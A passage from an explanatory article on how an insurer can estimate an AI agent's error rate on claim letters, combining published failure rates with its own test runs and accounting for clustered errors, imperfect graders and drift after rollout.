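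Tests aimed at the expensive mistake also help. The insurer could write a hundred letters designed to provoke it, such as claims just outside the policy's terms or from two customers with the same name. The results would show whether the weakness exists, but not how often it causes mistakes in ordinary work. The letters will never cover every case. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to an agent, and that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour is too expensive for most firms.

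### Using a published failure rate as a starting point

A firm with no results of its own has to start somewhere, and a published rate can serve if it counts for little. One simple method treats the rate as if it came from a small number of imaginary runs, then adds the firm's own:

estimate = (m × r + f) / (m + n),

where *r* is the published failure rate, *m* is the number of runs it is worth, *f* is the number of failures the firm has seen and *n* is the number of runs it has done.

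Suppose one manager starts from the 70 percent failure rate that agents had in the simulated software company, and another from a supplier's figure of 5 percent. Both treat their figure as worth ten runs. The agent then fails on one letter in ten:

| The firm's own runs | Estimate starting from 70% | Estimate starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 20% | 9.2% |
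| 200 | 12.9% | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 10.0% |

After 200 letters, which may be a few days' work, the managers' estimates are three percentage points apart. Each manager should choose how much weight to give the starting rate before seeing the results. A rate from a recent test of similar letters might deserve the weight of 50 runs or more, but the 80 percent figure is for whole projects, so it shouldn't be used in an estimate about letters.

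A published project failure rate is more relevant when the question is whether a whole pilot will pay off, because a firm runs few pilots and its own record grows slowly. The 75 percent failure rate among piloting firms in the MIT study came from only about ten firms, so a company could reasonably count it as at most ten pilots of its own. If the company counted it as ten and then succeeded in two of its first four pilots, it would estimate a failure rate of 68 percent. It could still be relying partly on the MIT figure several years later, when the models in that study would be very old.

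### When the sample misleads

All of this arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, that graders notice every failure and that live work resembles the test.

Errors often share a cause. If 300 letters come from 30 customers with ten letters each, and one customer's letters tend to go right or wrong together, they may contain about as much information as 55 independent letters. If the test finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is then more than 5 percent instead of 1. Chatrath and colleagues handle this by treating the customer or patient as the unit of analysis and counting several attempts at one case as a single case. Shared causes can also make errors cluster in time. An agent that picks up an outdated excess amount from a template will put it in every letter until somebody notices, so the insurer could go months with no errors and then have 200 in an afternoon.

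Graders miss things, as Deloitte's reviewers apparently did. If they find only half of the serious mistakes, 300 letters graded clean support an upper limit of 2 percent on the serious mistake rate. A firm can measure the share its graders find by adding letters with known errors to the pile and counting how many they catch.

Live work may become less like the sample over time. A storm may bring in kinds of claim that were rare last year, or customers may learn which phrases get a quick payment. The way people oversee the agent can change too. Handlers who know they are part of a trial may check drafts more carefully than they will a year later, and Claude Code's users approved fewer individual actions as they gained experience. A rescue rate measured in the first month may therefore overstate the rate in the twelfth.

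After the rollout, the insurer can track some of this by auditing 50 randomly chosen letters each week. A year with no failures found would give 2,600 letters and an upper limit of about 0.12 percent on the failure rate, provided nothing important changed. If the supplier replaces the model in June, the earlier letters come from the old system. They can still count as a starting estimate with reduced weight, but the first four weeks without failures on the new model would, by themselves, only show that the rate is below about 1.5 percent.
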